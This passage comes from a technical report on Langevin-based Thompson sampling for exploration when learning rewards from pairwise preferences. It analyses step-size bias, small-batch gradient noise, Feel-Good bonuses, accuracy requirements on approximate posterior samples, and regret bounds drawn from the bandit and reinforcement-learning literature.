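The correct variance is 1/λ. The sampler's variance is 11% too large at hλ = 0.2 and twice the correct value at hλ = 1, and it does not converge when hλ ≥ 2.

A step size that works early in learning will later be too large, because λ grows with the data. Suppose the prior has precision 1 and each comparison is a near-tie with x = 1, which adds 1/4 to λ. With h fixed at 0.1, the variance is double the correct value after 36 comparisons, and hλ reaches 2 after 76. The iterates won't diverge, since each comparison moves θ by at most h|x| per step, but they will keep overshooting the peak. The agent therefore has to shrink h roughly in inverse proportion to the number of comparisons.

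Shrinking h slows the sampler in directions with lower precision. The same h applies in every direction, so it must be small enough for the one with the highest precision. In a direction with precision λ, the sampler needs about 1/(hλ) steps for the effect of its starting point to fade. If one direction has had 10,000 near-tie comparisons and another has had none, their precisions are about 2,501 and 1. If hλ is kept at 0.2 in the first direction, the sampler needs about 12,500 steps in the second. In general, the number of steps grows in proportion to the condition number.

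The agent can remove the bias with a Metropolis test, which accepts each proposed step with a probability chosen so that the long-run distribution is exactly the posterior. This gives the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA). The test requires the value of U as well as its gradient, so each step takes more computation.

### Warm starts, temperature, small batches and momentum

One new comparison usually changes the posterior very little, so the agent can start each round's chain where the last one ended. This warm start saves many steps, but it also makes successive samples similar. With step size h, a fraction (1 − hλ)^K of the old deviation from the mean remains after K steps in a direction with precision λ. Suppose hλ is 1/2 in the best-tested direction and the condition number is 1,000. Then 95% of the deviation in the least-tested direction remains after 100 steps, so the agent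 keeps acting on nearly the same guess in that direction, where it needs new guesses to explore.

Comparisons make this worse, because RPO's proof requires the comparator to be independent of the current noise, and with a warm start the previous round's policy no longer is. If the chain barely moves, the new policy is almost the same as its comparator, and the label provides almost no information. Running two chains with independent noise and comparing their best policies avoids the problem.

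The agent can also widen the samples on purpose. Replacing √(2h) with √(2h/β) makes the chain sample from e^(−βU), where 1/β is the temperature. For a nearly Gaussian posterior, this multiplies the variance by 1/β in every direction.

When the comparison history is long, computing even one gradient takes a lot of computation. Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Welling and Teh introduced in 2011, estimates the gradient from a small random batch, scaled up to the size of the full dataset. Using a batch of 100 from 10,000 comparisons reduces the computation per step by about 99%, but the estimation error adds further noise to the samples.

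Underdamped Langevin sampling gives θ a velocity v:

v ← (1 − γh)v − h∇U(θ) + √(2γh)·ξ, then θ ← θ + hv,

where γ is a friction coefficient. The ordinary sampler performs a random walk along directions with little curvature and often retraces its steps. Momentum keeps θ moving the same way for longer. For multi-armed bandits with strongly log-concave reward models, Zheng, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Approximate Thompson Sampling with Underdamped Langevin Monte Carlo*, reduced the sampling cost of logarithmic regret from order d to order √d.

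### Regret proofs for numerical rewards

The regret proofs for Langevin exploration cover agents that see numerical rewards. *On Thompson Sampling with Langevin Algorithms* proved in 2020 that approximate samples can preserve logarithmic regret in multi-armed bandits. In *Langevin Monte Carlo for Contextual Bandits* (2022), Xu, Zheng and colleagues proved a worst-case regret bound of order d^(3/2)·√T, up to logarithmic factors, for linear bandits whose available actions can change each round. This matches the best bound they know of for Thompson sampling with exact Gaussian draws and infinitely many actions.

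The proof relies on the gradient of the squared loss being linear in θ. Each step therefore multiplies θ by a fixed matrix, then adds a fixed vector and Gaussian noise. From a non-random starting point, the iterates are exactly Gaussian, and their mean and covariance can be calculated. A warm start carries over noise from earlier rounds, which the calculation can include. The theorem's step size makes the variance in the best-tested direction a third too large, but this doesn't prevent the samples from being optimistic. For comparisons, the gradient contains the logistic function σ(θ·x), so the iterates are not Gaussian and this calculation doesn't apply.

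The number of steps per round in the theorem is proportional to the condition number, which can grow as fast as the number of rounds. Xu and colleagues ran 100 steps per round in their simulations. With d = 20, T = 10,000 and a 5% failure probability, the theorem's formula for their linear problem gives about nine steps per unit of condition number, so 100 steps satisfy the theorem only when the condition number is at most about 11. The method still had the lowest regret in their simulated linear, logistic and quadratic bandits, averaged over 10 runs. On a bandit version of the CIFAR-10 image dataset, it took 9 seconds to choose actions for 1,000 rounds, compared with 174 for a neural Thompson sampling method that uses a Gaussian approximation. Most of the total time, 663 and 776 seconds respectively, went to training.

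*Provable and Practical* (Ishfaq, Lan and colleagues, 2023) uses the same sampler in value iteration. Like RLSVI, its algorithm, LMC-LSVI (Langevin Monte Carlo least-squares value iteration), works backwards from the last step, but it takes noisy gradient steps on the regression loss instead of fitting the value regression and adding Gaussian noise. In a linear MDP, the regret is of order d^(3/2)·H²·√T over T episodes, up to logarithms (the paper gives H^(3/2) because its T counts individual steps). With d = 10 and H = 5, this is about seven times smaller than the leading term in Zanette and colleagues' bound for RLSVI.

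However, the theorem never guarantees the bound with more than about 88% probability. Ishfaq and colleagues fix this by running several chains and using the highest of their value estimates. Using the highest estimate should also remove the clipping problem in randomized value iteration, if that estimate is optimistic in every state.

LMC-LSVI learns the unknown dynamics, but its regression needs an observed reward at every step. A preference-based version could use comparisons to sample the reward and regression to sample the future values, as PR-LSVI does with Gaussian noise. The gradient for the reward part would again be logistic, which the proof does not cover.

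### Favouring hypotheses that promise more

Even perfect posterior samples can explore too little on a particular problem. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, 2021) gives an example with two actions and a uniform prior over N candidate reward functions. Action 1 is worth 0.5 under every candidate, while action 2 is worth 1 under the true function and less than 0.5 under the others. Unless the agent draws the true function, it chooses action 1 and learns nothing, because all the candidates agree on that action's value. With a million candidates, there is a 99% chance that it never tries action 2 in 10,000 rounds. Zhang notes that perturbing the data doesn't help either, because the data do not favour any candidate over another.

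The Bayesian regret bounds still hold, because the prior gives this problem almost no weight.

Feel-Good Thompson Sampling changes the distribution the agent samples from. For every past round, it multiplies each candidate's weight by e^(μm), where m is the value of the best action under that candidate, capped at a constant, and μ is a small positive number. In the example, m is 1 for the true function and 0.5 for the rest, so the true function gains a factor of e^(μ/2) over each of the others per round. With μ = 1/√T = 0.01, it becomes as probable as the other 999,999 combined after about 2,800 rounds, even if the agent never tries action 2 before then.

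For linear bandits, the bonus improves the worst-case regret bound from order d^(3/2)·√T to order d√T, because the agent no longer needs to widen its noise in every direction to make optimistic samples common. The improvement carries over to linear MDPs. *More Efficient Randomized Exploration for Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Sampling* (Ishfaq, Tan and colleagues, 2024) combines the bonus with ordinary or underdamped Langevin sampling and obtains order dH²√T over T episodes. Its general analysis splits the regret into the regret of an exact sampler plus a term for sampling error. The paper also assumes numerical rewards.

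### The version for comparisons

*Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Li, Zhao and Gu, 2024) adapted the method to one-step problems in which the agent sees a prompt, shows two responses and learns which one the judge prefers. Each round, the agent draws two reward vectors independently and shows the best response under each.

Since labels reveal only differences in reward, the bonus of Li and colleagues is relative to the other response. For the first of the two draws, the agent samples from e^(−U) with

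U(θ) = −log p₀(θ) + Σᵢ [ η·ℓᵢ(θ) − μ·max over a of θ·(φ(a) − φ(aᵢ′)) ].

Here ℓᵢ is the logistic loss for label i, η sets the weight of each label, and aᵢ′ is the response chosen using the other draw in round i. The last term is μ times Δ(θ) from RPO's proof, so reward vectors that imply a large advantage over the comparator become more likely.

With η = 1/4 and μ = 1/(10e^B√T), where B is the largest absolute reward, the expected regret is of order e^B·d√T for every true reward vector in the class, up to logarithmic factors. Reward differences can reach 2B, so under the logistic curve √κ = e^B + e^(−B), and the bound is of order d√(κT). This is smaller than RPO's bound by a factor of √d, though RPO's bound covers whole trajectories. Li and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on d√T in the worst case. The upper bound assumes that both draws come exactly from the modified posterior.

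The bonus makes it harder to approximate exact sampling. With a linear reward and a Gaussian prior, the ordinary posterior is log-concave, but the bonus adds a convex function to the log-density, which can create extra peaks. For example, let the feature be +1 for seeking red squares and −1 for avoiding them. Suppose the two trajectories in each round are identical, and both seek red squares in half the rounds and avoid them in the other half. The labels then give no information about θ, while the bonus adds μt|θ| to the log-density after t rounds. With a standard normal prior, the resulting density has peaks at θ = μt and θ = −μt. A proof that Langevin sampling converges for log-concave distributions would not apply here.

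Li and colleagues used Langevin updates in their experiments. They call the updates SGLD, although the formula sums over all past comparisons. They simulated 2,500 rounds with 32 responses and d = 5, 10 and 15. The method had much lower regret than three algorithms based on confidence bounds or perturbed rewards. It did about as well with the bonus switched off, so the experiments give no evidence that the bonus mattered. The settings also differed from the theorem's. Each label had full weight instead of a quarter, and at d = 15 the bonus was about 48 times as large as the theorem's formula gives.

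The step size may have mattered more. It began at 0.005 and shrank by 1% after every round, so by round 1,500 it was about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹. Even with 100 updates per round, the noise added from then on would have had a combined standard deviation of about 0.005 per coordinate, while the posterior's standard deviation would have been at least 0.026 with a broad prior. The agent was therefore probably acting on nearly fixed reward vectors for the last 1,000 rounds. The low regret may come partly from exploration ending at a good time rather than from accurate posterior samples.

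A limited search found no regret proof for Langevin sampling from preference data, for either single responses or trajectories. Without the bonus, the posterior for a linear reward is well suited to Langevin sampling, and existing theory shows that the chain converges. A regret proof still needs to connect the remaining sampling error to regret. The split that Ishfaq and colleagues use for numerical rewards suggests a way to do this, since a preference-based proof for exact samples could supply the first part.

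### A comparison of samplers

In *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits*, Anand and Liaw (2025) tested how the bonus performs with approximate samples, using only tasks with numerical rewards. They conclude that the bonus generally helps in linear and logistic bandits but tends to hurt with neural networks, though their figures support the second claim better than the first.

In a linear bandit with d = 20, they varied the bonus weight μ over 10 runs of 10,000 rounds. The table gives the average final regret.

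| Sampler | μ = 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langevin | 62.6 | 62.7 | 50.8 | 235.8 | 612.7 |
| MALA | 61.3 | 62.7 | 63.7 | 212.8 | 528.3 |

The only sizeable gain is for Langevin sampling at μ = 0.1, but it is only about twice its standard error, which is weak evidence given the number of settings tested. The losses at 0.5 and above are much larger than this gain. In the logistic bandit, a bonus of 0.5 reduced the regret of Langevin sampling from 203 to 185 but raised that of MALA from 194 to 213. Both changes are small compared with the variation between runs.

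The neural tasks turn classification datasets into bandits, with a reward of 1 for choosing the correct label. Each number in the next table is an average over five runs. The smoothed version replaces the hard cap in the bonus with a gradual one. The last column gives results for an agent that follows its fitted network but sometimes acts at random.

| Dataset | Langevin | With bonus | With smoothed bonus | Occasional random actions |
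|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2,457 | 3,505 | 4,506 | 2,658 |
| Covertype | 7,594 | 7,568 | 8,006 | 4,629 |
| Magic Telescope | 2,220 | 2,198 | 2,193 | 2,005 |
| Mushroom | 351 | 435 | 410 | 154 |
| Shuttle | 210 | 214 | 1,503 | 372 |
| MNIST | 1,706 | 2,882 | 1,947 | 1,905 |

The bonus gave no clear improvement on any dataset and sometimes made results much worse. Plain Langevin sampling did better than occasional random actions on three datasets and worse on the other three. Anand and Liaw suggest that small-batch training already provides a good deal of exploration, and that the bonus pushes the sampler away from plausible networks.

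Several refinements that should improve the samples also failed to reduce regret. Underdamped sampling had higher regret than ordinary Langevin sampling in the linear bandit. Preconditioning, which rescales the steps to cancel differences in curvature, raised regret from 63 to 134 in the linear bandit with d = 20 and from 203 to 890 in the logistic one. A small-batch method with a correction to reduce gradient noise did nearly as well as full gradients at d = 20, but at d = 40 its average regret was about 19,000, compared with 129 for full gradients. Adding a Metropolis test (MALA) did help at d = 40, reducing regret from 129 to 101.

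However, low regret doesn't show that the samples were accurate. In the linear bandit, the agent can draw exactly from the Gaussian posterior, but Thompson sampling with exact draws had a regret of 115 at d = 20, nearly twice that of the Langevin sampler. The methods' samples differed in spread, and the tuned Langevin sampler's spread probably suited this problem better. Testing accuracy would require comparing the Langevin samples with exact draws.

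### When the reward is a neural network

The same update works for a reward network. If r(τ) is the network's total reward for a trajectory, the gradient for one comparison becomes

(σ(r(τ¹) − r(τ⁰)) − y)·(∇r(τ¹) − ∇r(τ⁰)),

which ordinary backpropagation computes. But the posterior over the weights is no longer log-concave, and the sampler can fail in ways that don't arise with a linear reward.

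The posterior over a neural reward model's weights can have many separate peaks. Some are equivalent, because swapping two hidden units together with their connections changes the weights but not the reward. A sampler loses nothing by finding only one of these. Other peaks represent different explanations of the same labels and would lead to different policies. The expected time for a Langevin chain to cross between two peaks grows roughly exponentially with the height of the barrier between them, measured in U, the negative log posterior. U includes a term for each comparison, so the barrier typically grows with the data. If each comparison adds 0.1 to the barrier, the crossing time contains a factor of about 22,000 after 100 comparisons and nearly 500 million after 200.

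The posterior also has directions that are almost or completely flat. In a network with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, doubling the weights and biases that feed into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the reward unchanged. Adding a constant to the reward of every step gives another flat direction, because it doesn't affect any comparison. Slow movement along these directions does no harm because they don't affect which policy is best. Slow movement does harm along directions that are flat for the trajectories compared so far but not for untried ones. The chain moves most slowly along these directions, even though the agent's samples most need to differ there.

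More data doesn't turn such a posterior into a Gaussian. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals et al., 2026) explains that the usual theorem requires an invertible Fisher information matrix, which neural networks generally lack. This matrix measures how strongly the data distinguish nearby weights. A neural network's posterior can also shift abruptly from one region of weights to another as the dataset grows. A warm-started chain could remain in the old region long after most of the probability has moved. Its samples would still vary from step to step, so the agent might not detect the problem.

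For deep networks, Ishfaq and colleagues used a version of SGLD based on Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, because uneven curvature and saddle points slow down the ordinary update. The agent matched or outperformed established exploration methods on several difficult Atari games. But the adaptive term changes the direction of the steps without a matching change in the noise, so the distribution proportional to e^(−U) is no longer stationary, and the iterates are not guaranteed to follow the posterior even in the long run. The Atari agent also received numerical rewards rather than preferences. To learn from human choices between language-model responses, *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) uses an epistemic neural network, which is built to represent its own uncertainty, instead of a Langevin chain.

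## How accurate the sampler must be

An agent that stops its Langevin chain after a few hundred steps draws rewards from some distribution Q instead of the posterior Π. It repeats this error every round, and each draw also determines what data the agent collects next, so a small error per round can still increase regret a lot. Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, proved that a constant error, however small, can make regret grow in proportion to T. They studied ordinary bandits, in which the agent picks one of a few arms and sees a numerical reward.

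### Two ways for a constant error to cause linear regret

Phan and colleagues measure the error with α-divergences, a family that includes both forms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. KL(Π, Q), the average of log(Π/Q) over draws from Π, is large when Q gives too little weight to hypotheses that are plausible under Π. KL(Q, Π), the average of log(Q/Π) over draws from Q, is large when Q often returns hypotheses that are nearly impossible under Π.

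Suppose the sampler, whose output has distribution Q, returns an exact draw from the posterior Π 99% of the time and otherwise returns a fixed hypothesis under which the worse of two arms looks better. The density of Q is then at least 0.99 times that of Π everywhere, so KL(Π, Q) is at most log(1/0.99), or about 0.01. But the agent keeps picking the worse arm in at least 1% of rounds, even after the data have nearly ruled out that hypothesis.

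An error of the same size can also stop exploration altogether. Suppose arm 1 is better, but the prior gives arm 2 a 99% chance of being better, and rewards from arm 2 carry no information about the gap between the arms. Let Q be the posterior restricted to hypotheses under which arm 2 is better. KL(Q, Π) is again about 0.01, and the total variation distance is 1%. An agent that samples from Q always picks arm 2, so it learns nothing about the gap and the error stays at 1%. It loses the whole gap in every round, rather than 1% of it. With exact draws, it would try arm 1 about once in 100 rounds and soon find out that arm 1 is better.

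These theorems show how badly a sampler can do under a given limit on the divergence, but a particular sampler with the same error may do much better. In a simulation with two Gaussian arms and a misleading prior, Phan and colleagues made the posterior's standard deviation 4.5 times too large or 0.3 times its correct size. Both changes increased average regret over 100 rounds, across 1,000 runs. The divergences were large, about 2 and 1.5. But a sampling distribution that is always 4.5 times too wide still narrows as data arrive, so the agent eventually stops confusing the arms.

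As a remedy, Phan and colleagues propose picking an arm uniformly at random with probability pₜ, where pₜ shrinks to zero but its sum over all rounds is infinite. With pₜ = 1/t, there are about 14 random picks in the first million rounds. These picks force the posterior to settle on the best arm. If KL(Q, Π) stays below a constant of any size, the sampler must eventually settle on that arm too, and regret grows more slowly than T.

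They don't give a rate, and the improvement can be slow. A sampler with KL(Q, Π) = 2 can still pick the worse arm 18% of the time when that arm's posterior probability of being best is one in a million, and 8% of the time when it is one in a trillion. The remedy doesn't help with the first failure, where the agent keeps picking an arm it has already tested enough.

### Limiting the error in both directions

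Huang, Lam and Zhang (2024), in *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits*, rule out both failures by limiting two α-divergences at once, one with α above 1 and one with α below 0. With α = 2 and α = −1, a limit of ε on each means that

∫ Π²/Q ≤ 1 + 2ε and ∫ Q²/Π ≤ 1 + 2ε.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, any event A then satisfies

Π(A)² / (1 + 2ε) ≤ Q(A) ≤ √( Π(A)·(1 + 2ε) ).

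The left side keeps optimistic samples (one choice of A) from becoming too rare, and the right side keeps samples far from the fitted reward (another choice of A) from becoming too common. In the first failure above, ∫ Q²/Π grows without limit as the posterior narrows. In the second, ∫ Π²/Q is infinite because Q gives zero probability to hypotheses that are possible under Π.

For any finite ε, Huang and colleagues prove a worst-case regret bound of order d^(3/2)·√T, up to logarithmic factors. Abeille and Lazaric proved the same rate for exact draws from a widened Gaussian, which is Π here. Huang and colleagues also show that limiting only one divergence can still allow linear regret.

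The constants may be much worse, however. If 15.9% of exact draws are optimistic, the inequality with ε = 1 guarantees only that at least 0.8% of approximate draws are, and the regret bound is inversely proportional to this share. The guarantee also weakens exponentially with the number of features, d. If the sampler's variance is a third too small in every direction, ∫ Π²/Q is 1.155^d, which is about 18 at d = 20 and 1.8 million at d = 100. At d = 20, the guaranteed share of optimistic samples is about 0.14%, while the actual share is 11%. The gap arises because the divergence adds up the errors in all 20 directions, although only one direction determines whether a sample is optimistic.

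### How fast the error has to shrink

If the sampler's error is limited only in total variation distance, that error has to shrink as data accumulate to keep regret low. *On Thompson Sampling with Langevin Algorithms* shows this with two Gaussian arms of means 1 and 0. After n pulls of the worse arm, the sampler returns an exact posterior draw for that arm's mean with probability 1 − n^(−a) and returns 2 otherwise, so its total variation error is at most n^(−a). The other arm's samples are usually close to 1, so a returned 2 usually makes the agent pick the worse arm and lose one unit of reward. Since n can't exceed the number of rounds T, the chance of this in each round is at least of order T^(−a), and regret over T rounds is at least of order T^(1−a).

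The sum of the errors over all rounds gives a rough idea of this loss:

| Error in round t | Sum over a million rounds |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 |
| t^(−1/2) | about 2,000 |
| 1/t | about 14 |

The paper's argument requires an error at most of order 1/n for logarithmic regret, but the paper concludes that the error must be Ω(1/n), which means at least of order 1/n.

Even an error of 1/n is too large in this example, because n counts pulls of the worse arm instead of rounds. After n pulls, the agent takes about n rounds to pull that arm again, so it makes N pulls in about N²/2 rounds. In a million rounds it pulls the worse arm about 1,400 times, and regret grows as √T. If the error depends on the number of pulls, it has to shrink much faster than 1/n for regret to be logarithmic.

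### The logarithmic bound for Langevin sampling

The same paper's main theorem allows a larger error, of order 1/√n, but measures it by Wasserstein distance. The Wasserstein distance of order p averages the p-th power of the distance that probability mass has to move, then takes the p-th root. A large p gives heavy weight to even a small amount of mass that is far from where it should be. In the two-arm example with a = 1, the Wasserstein distance is roughly 2n^(−1/p). At p = 2 it shrinks as 1/√n, but at p = 10 it takes 1,024 pulls to fall from 2 to 1. The theorem requires the distance to shrink at least as fast as 1/√n for every p, which excludes the example.

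The theorem assumes that each reward adds curvature between m and L to the negative log-likelihood in every direction. The condition number r is at least L/m. For each arm, the agent starts the chain where the last one ended and uses a step size of order 1/n. The number of steps per round and the batch size are both of order r², regardless of n. According to the theorem, the samples then stay within order 1/√n of the posterior, and expected regret is of order log T.

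The constants in the appendix are large. When r = 10, the chain needs about 64,000 steps per round with full gradients, or 128,000 with batches of 3,200 rewards.

The regret proof relies on two properties of the samples. They must concentrate around the truth at a rate of 1/√n, with thin tails, so that the agent stops picking bad arms. They must also spread widely enough that the best arm's sampled value is often close to or above its true value, even after unlucky early rewards. The posterior may be too narrow for this, so for exact sampling the paper widens it by multiplying the posterior's log-density by 1/(8dr³). For Langevin sampling, the agent adds Gaussian noise of similar width to the chain's final iterate.

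The theorem allows the sampler an error of order 1/√n, which is as large as the posterior's width. Even a chain that always returned the true parameter, with no randomness, would therefore satisfy the accuracy condition. The proof relies on the Gaussian noise added at the end for exploration.

### What small batches do to the samples

The claim that a fixed batch size is enough fails on a simple test. Suppose an arm's rewards have an unknown mean θ and variance 1, and the prior is flat. After n rewards, the posterior is a Gaussian around their average with variance 1/n. With step size c/n and a random batch of k rewards, whose average is b, the SGLD update is

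θ ← (1 − c)θ + c·b + √(2c/n)·ξ.

The batch average has a variance of about 1/k around the average of all the rewards. Setting the variance of θ before and after a step equal gives

variance of θ ≈ c / (k(2 − c)) + 2 / (n(2 − c)).

Both terms should shrink as n grows, but only the second does. The first doesn't because each step moves θ a fixed fraction c of the way toward a fresh batch average, regardless of how much data the agent has.

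In the simplest Gaussian case, the theorem's settings are c = 1/32 and k = 32, so the first term is about 0.0005, which equals the posterior variance after about 2,000 pulls. After a million pulls, the samples are 22 times too wide, and batch noise accounts for 99.8% of their variance. If two well-tested arms differ by 0.05, the worse arm then has a roughly 6% chance of getting the higher sample in each later round, so regret grows linearly.

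The mistake is in a lemma in the preprint's appendix. The lemma bounds the squared error of the batch gradient by a multiple of n/k, but for a Gaussian mean the squared error is about n²/k. The proof compares one sampled reward with each of the others and wrongly treats the errors in the n − 1 differences as if they averaged out, even though the same sampled reward appears in all of them. The logarithmic bound for full gradients doesn't need the lemma, so the mistake doesn't affect it.

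In the paper's simulations, SGLD and exact sampling differed little over 100 runs. This is consistent with the calculation, because batch noise is hard to notice until the agent has pulled an arm thousands of times.

Earlier work had described the effect. In *The True Cost of SGLD*, Nagapetyan, Duncan and colleagues (2017) found, in the same Gaussian example, that gradient noise grows as n² divided by the batch size. In *The promises and pitfalls of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, Brosse, Moulines and Durmus (2018) proved that in one-dimensional Bayesian linear regression, SGLD with a fixed batch size and a step size proportional to 1/n stays at least a constant Wasserstein distance from the posterior as n grows. In this setting, SGLD's samples behave much like those of ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which has no Langevin noise.

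The agent can restore accuracy by increasing the batch size in proportion to n, or by keeping the batch size fixed and shrinking the step size in proportion to 1/n². Either way, the total computation grows in proportion to n, as it does with full gradients. Nagapetyan and colleagues also conclude that small batches save almost no computation when the samples must be accurate.

A better solution is to subtract from each term in the batch the gradient of the same term at the best fit θ̂. The full gradient at θ̂ is zero, so this doesn't change the average. For a Gaussian mean, it removes the batch noise completely. For a comparison along x, the corrected term is

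(σ(θ·x) − σ(θ̂·x))·x,

which doesn't contain the label and is small whenever θ is close to θ̂. Brosse and colleagues show that a fixed batch is then enough, apart from the work of finding θ̂. An agent like RPO refits the reward anyway, so it already has θ̂. But their proof requires curvature that grows with n in every direction.

### Faster chains and single updates

The underdamped sampler of Zheng and colleagues reduces the amount of sampling needed for logarithmic regret from order d to √d. It keeps the same assumptions about curvature and also adds Gaussian noise at the end. The reduction follows from known convergence rates. Ordinary Langevin sampling needs on the order of d/e² steps to get within a Wasserstein distance e of the target, while the underdamped version needs on the order of √d/e. At d = 100 and e = 0.1, that is 10,000 steps compared with 100, ignoring constants. Zheng and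 colleagues state that the error must shrink as 1/n, which is stricter than the 1/√n in the theorem they build on. Their small-batch version scales up the batch gradient in the same way, so that gradient also has a squared error of order n²/k.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Langevin Thompson Sampling from A Stochastic Approximation Perspective*, avoid the problem by using each reward only once. Their algorithm, TS-SA (Thompson sampling with stochastic approximation), takes one noisy gradient step when a new reward arrives. The effective step size shrinks as 1/n, so in the Gaussian example the estimate moves a fraction of order 1/n of the way toward the new reward, while SGLD moves a fixed fraction of the way toward each batch. The variance of the estimate then shrinks as 1/n without any batches.

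Before choosing an arm, the agent adds fresh Gaussian noise to each arm's estimate. Wang and colleagues prove that regret grows as log T on a fixed problem and as √(KT) in the worst case over problems with K arms, up to logarithmic factors. They don't show that the samples are close to the posterior in any round, and the samples can be far from it. In the Gaussian example, with an effective step of about 2/n and a good initial guess, their formula requires added noise with variance at least 768/n, while the posterior variance is 1/n.

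The experiments used a modified version that starts by pulling each arm several times and averages the gradients of several recent rewards in each update, whereas the theorem covers updates based on a single reward. About 20 initial pulls per arm and about 20 rewards per update worked well, but with very few of either, regret could grow almost linearly over the simulated rounds.

### Why these theorems don't cover comparisons

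The Langevin theorem assumes that every observation adds curvature of at least m > 0 in every direction. A comparison along x adds only a multiple of the rank-one matrix xxᵀ, which gives no curvature perpendicular to x. With 20 features, each comparison adds no curvature in 19 independent directions, so m is zero. The theorem also assumes that rewards have a smooth density on the real line, but a comparison's label is either 0 or 1 and has no such density.

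With a Gaussian prior and a linear reward, the chain still converges, but the curvature may grow with the data in some directions and stay at its prior value in others. A Wasserstein error bound of order 1/√n is then too loose where the curvature grows or stricter than necessary where it doesn't. The accuracy condition should instead depend on direction, for example by limiting the error along u to a multiple of the uncertainty that the design matrix Σ assigns to u. A fixed number of steps wouldn't be enough, because the condition number can grow with the number of comparisons.

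Long episodes would make the constants very large even with a single unknown, where the rank isn't a problem. If every comparison has x = 1 and reward gaps can reach H, the curvature lies between 1/κ and 1/4, so the condition number is κ/4. At H = 5 this is about 37, and the formula for full gradients would give 900,000 steps per round.

### Two error budgets for √T regret

None of these papers establishes how accurate the draws must be for a preference-based agent. The two conditions below are this report's own calculations of how much total variation error a regret proof for exact draws can tolerate. Both use the fact that if two distributions are within total variation distance ε, they can be sampled jointly so that the two draws differ with probability at most ε.

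The first condition applies when the proof bounds the loss in each round for every possible history. The RPO proof has this form. Whatever data the agent has collected, a draw from the right Gaussian gives an expected loss of at most C·E‖v‖, ignoring rare failures, where v is the feature difference that the agent is about to test. The constant C is of order ρ/p, where ρ is the radius of the noise and p the probability of optimism. Suppose the actual draw has error εₜ and that ‖v‖ is at most 1. Replacing the exact draw by the actual one changes the expected loss by at most Hεₜ and the expected uncertainty by at most εₜ, so

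expected loss ≤ C·E‖v‖ + (C + H)·εₜ,

where v now comes from the actual draw. The sum of these uncertainties is still of order √(dT), up to logarithms, because that bound holds for any sequence of comparisons. The sampler therefore adds at most (C + H)·Σₜ εₜ to the regret of the new policies, and counting the comparators roughly doubles this. If εₜ = t^(−1/2), the errors sum to about 2√T and the √T rate survives.

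The same condition works for PbTS, with C + H replaced by a small multiple of H. Its proof compares the sampled model with the true one given the history, and Bayes' rule gives the correct posterior for any history, including one produced by approximate draws. The guarantee still covers only Bayesian regret. In the earlier example where the agent never tries the better arm, that problem has a prior probability of 1%, so an error of 1% per round adds only 1% of the gap to the average loss, but the agent loses the whole gap every round on that problem.

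The second condition is for a theorem that bounds only the total regret of an agent with exact draws. One then has to compare whole runs. The exact and approximate agents behave identically until their draws first differ, which happens within T rounds with probability at most Σₜ εₜ. After that they collect different data, and the theorem no longer limits the approximate agent's loss, which could be as much as 2HT. To keep the extra regret below √T with a constant error ε, it is enough that

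2HT · Tε ≤ √T, or ε ≤ 1 / (2H·T^(3/2)).

At T = 10,000 and H = 5, this is 10^(−7). The first condition allows a 1% error in the last round, which is 100,000 times as large.

The difference matters most for a plain Langevin chain, whose samples stay biased however long it runs. In one direction with precision λ, the excess variance calculated earlier for step size h corresponds to a total variation error of about 0.12hλ. An error of 1% requires hλ of about 0.08, and an error of 10^(−7) requires a step size 100,000 times smaller. A chain with a Metropolis test (MALA) avoids this bias. If each of its steps shrinks the remaining error by a fixed factor, reaching 10^(−7) takes 3.5 times as many steps as reaching 1%.

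Both conditions require the error to be small given the full history, including the agent's earlier draws. A warm-started chain that has barely moved falls far short of this requirement, even if its draws follow the posterior when averaged over many runs.

### Proofs that don't need the posterior

Both error budgets are sufficient for √T regret, but neither is necessary. Suppose a chain's target is RPO's Gaussian, but its step size is so large that the variance doubles in every direction. The total variation error is then at least 17% in every round, far outside both budgets. The RPO proof still works, because the probability of an optimistic sample rises from 16% to 24% and the noise vector is only about 1.4 times as long.

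The optimism proof requires draws that stay near the fitted estimate and are optimistic often enough. It also requires a comparator that doesn't depend on the current noise. The two requirements on the draws are the preference-based counterparts of concentration and spread in the bandit proofs. They allow some errors in the shape of the sampling distribution that would invalidate a proof based on closeness to the posterior.

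For comparisons, however, even a chain that sampled the posterior exactly wouldn't meet the conditions of the RPO proof. By the earlier estimate, RPO's Gaussian has between d and κd/4 times the posterior's variance, depending on how lopsided the comparisons are. To match it by raising the temperature, an agent would have to use the larger factor in every direction, about 375 at d = 10 and H = 5. In directions tested only by lopsided pairs, the variance would then be κ/4 times what the proof requires, and the regret bound would grow with κ instead of √κ. Perneczky and colleagues' proof for logistic bandits may be a better starting point because it accounts for the slope of each comparison, though it requires a long warm-up.

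The agent could also add RPO's Gaussian noise to the chain's final iterate, much as the Langevin bandit algorithm does. That would restore the guarantee as long as the iterate stays close enough to the fitted reward. But the proof would also work if the agent skipped the chain and added the noise directly to the fitted reward, as RPO already does.

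## Reward networks and language models

RPO's noise depends on a design matrix with d² entries for a reward with d features. The matrix has 400 entries for 20 features, but would need about 8 × 10¹⁹ for a language model with nine billion weights. Langevin sampling doesn't need the matrix, but a chain can take far too long to move from one peak of a network's posterior to another. For large networks, developers therefore often train an ensemble of models, each with its own random perturbation, and treat each model as one draw from the posterior.

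In ensemble sampling, the agent picks a member of the ensemble at random and acts as if it were right. *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models* (2023) describes a version for language models in which the agent picks one member for each prompt and uses it to generate both responses.

Ensemble size matters because the agent keeps reusing the same samples. In RPO's proof, every fresh draw has at least a 15.9% chance of being optimistic. If ensemble members were independent draws with exactly that chance, the probability of having no optimistic member would be 42% for an ensemble of five, 6% for 16, and about three in 100 million for 100. If no member is optimistic, drawing again from the ensemble doesn't help. The agent has to wait for new labels to change the members, and it may never collect labels in the direction it has neglected.

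### What each random ingredient stands in for

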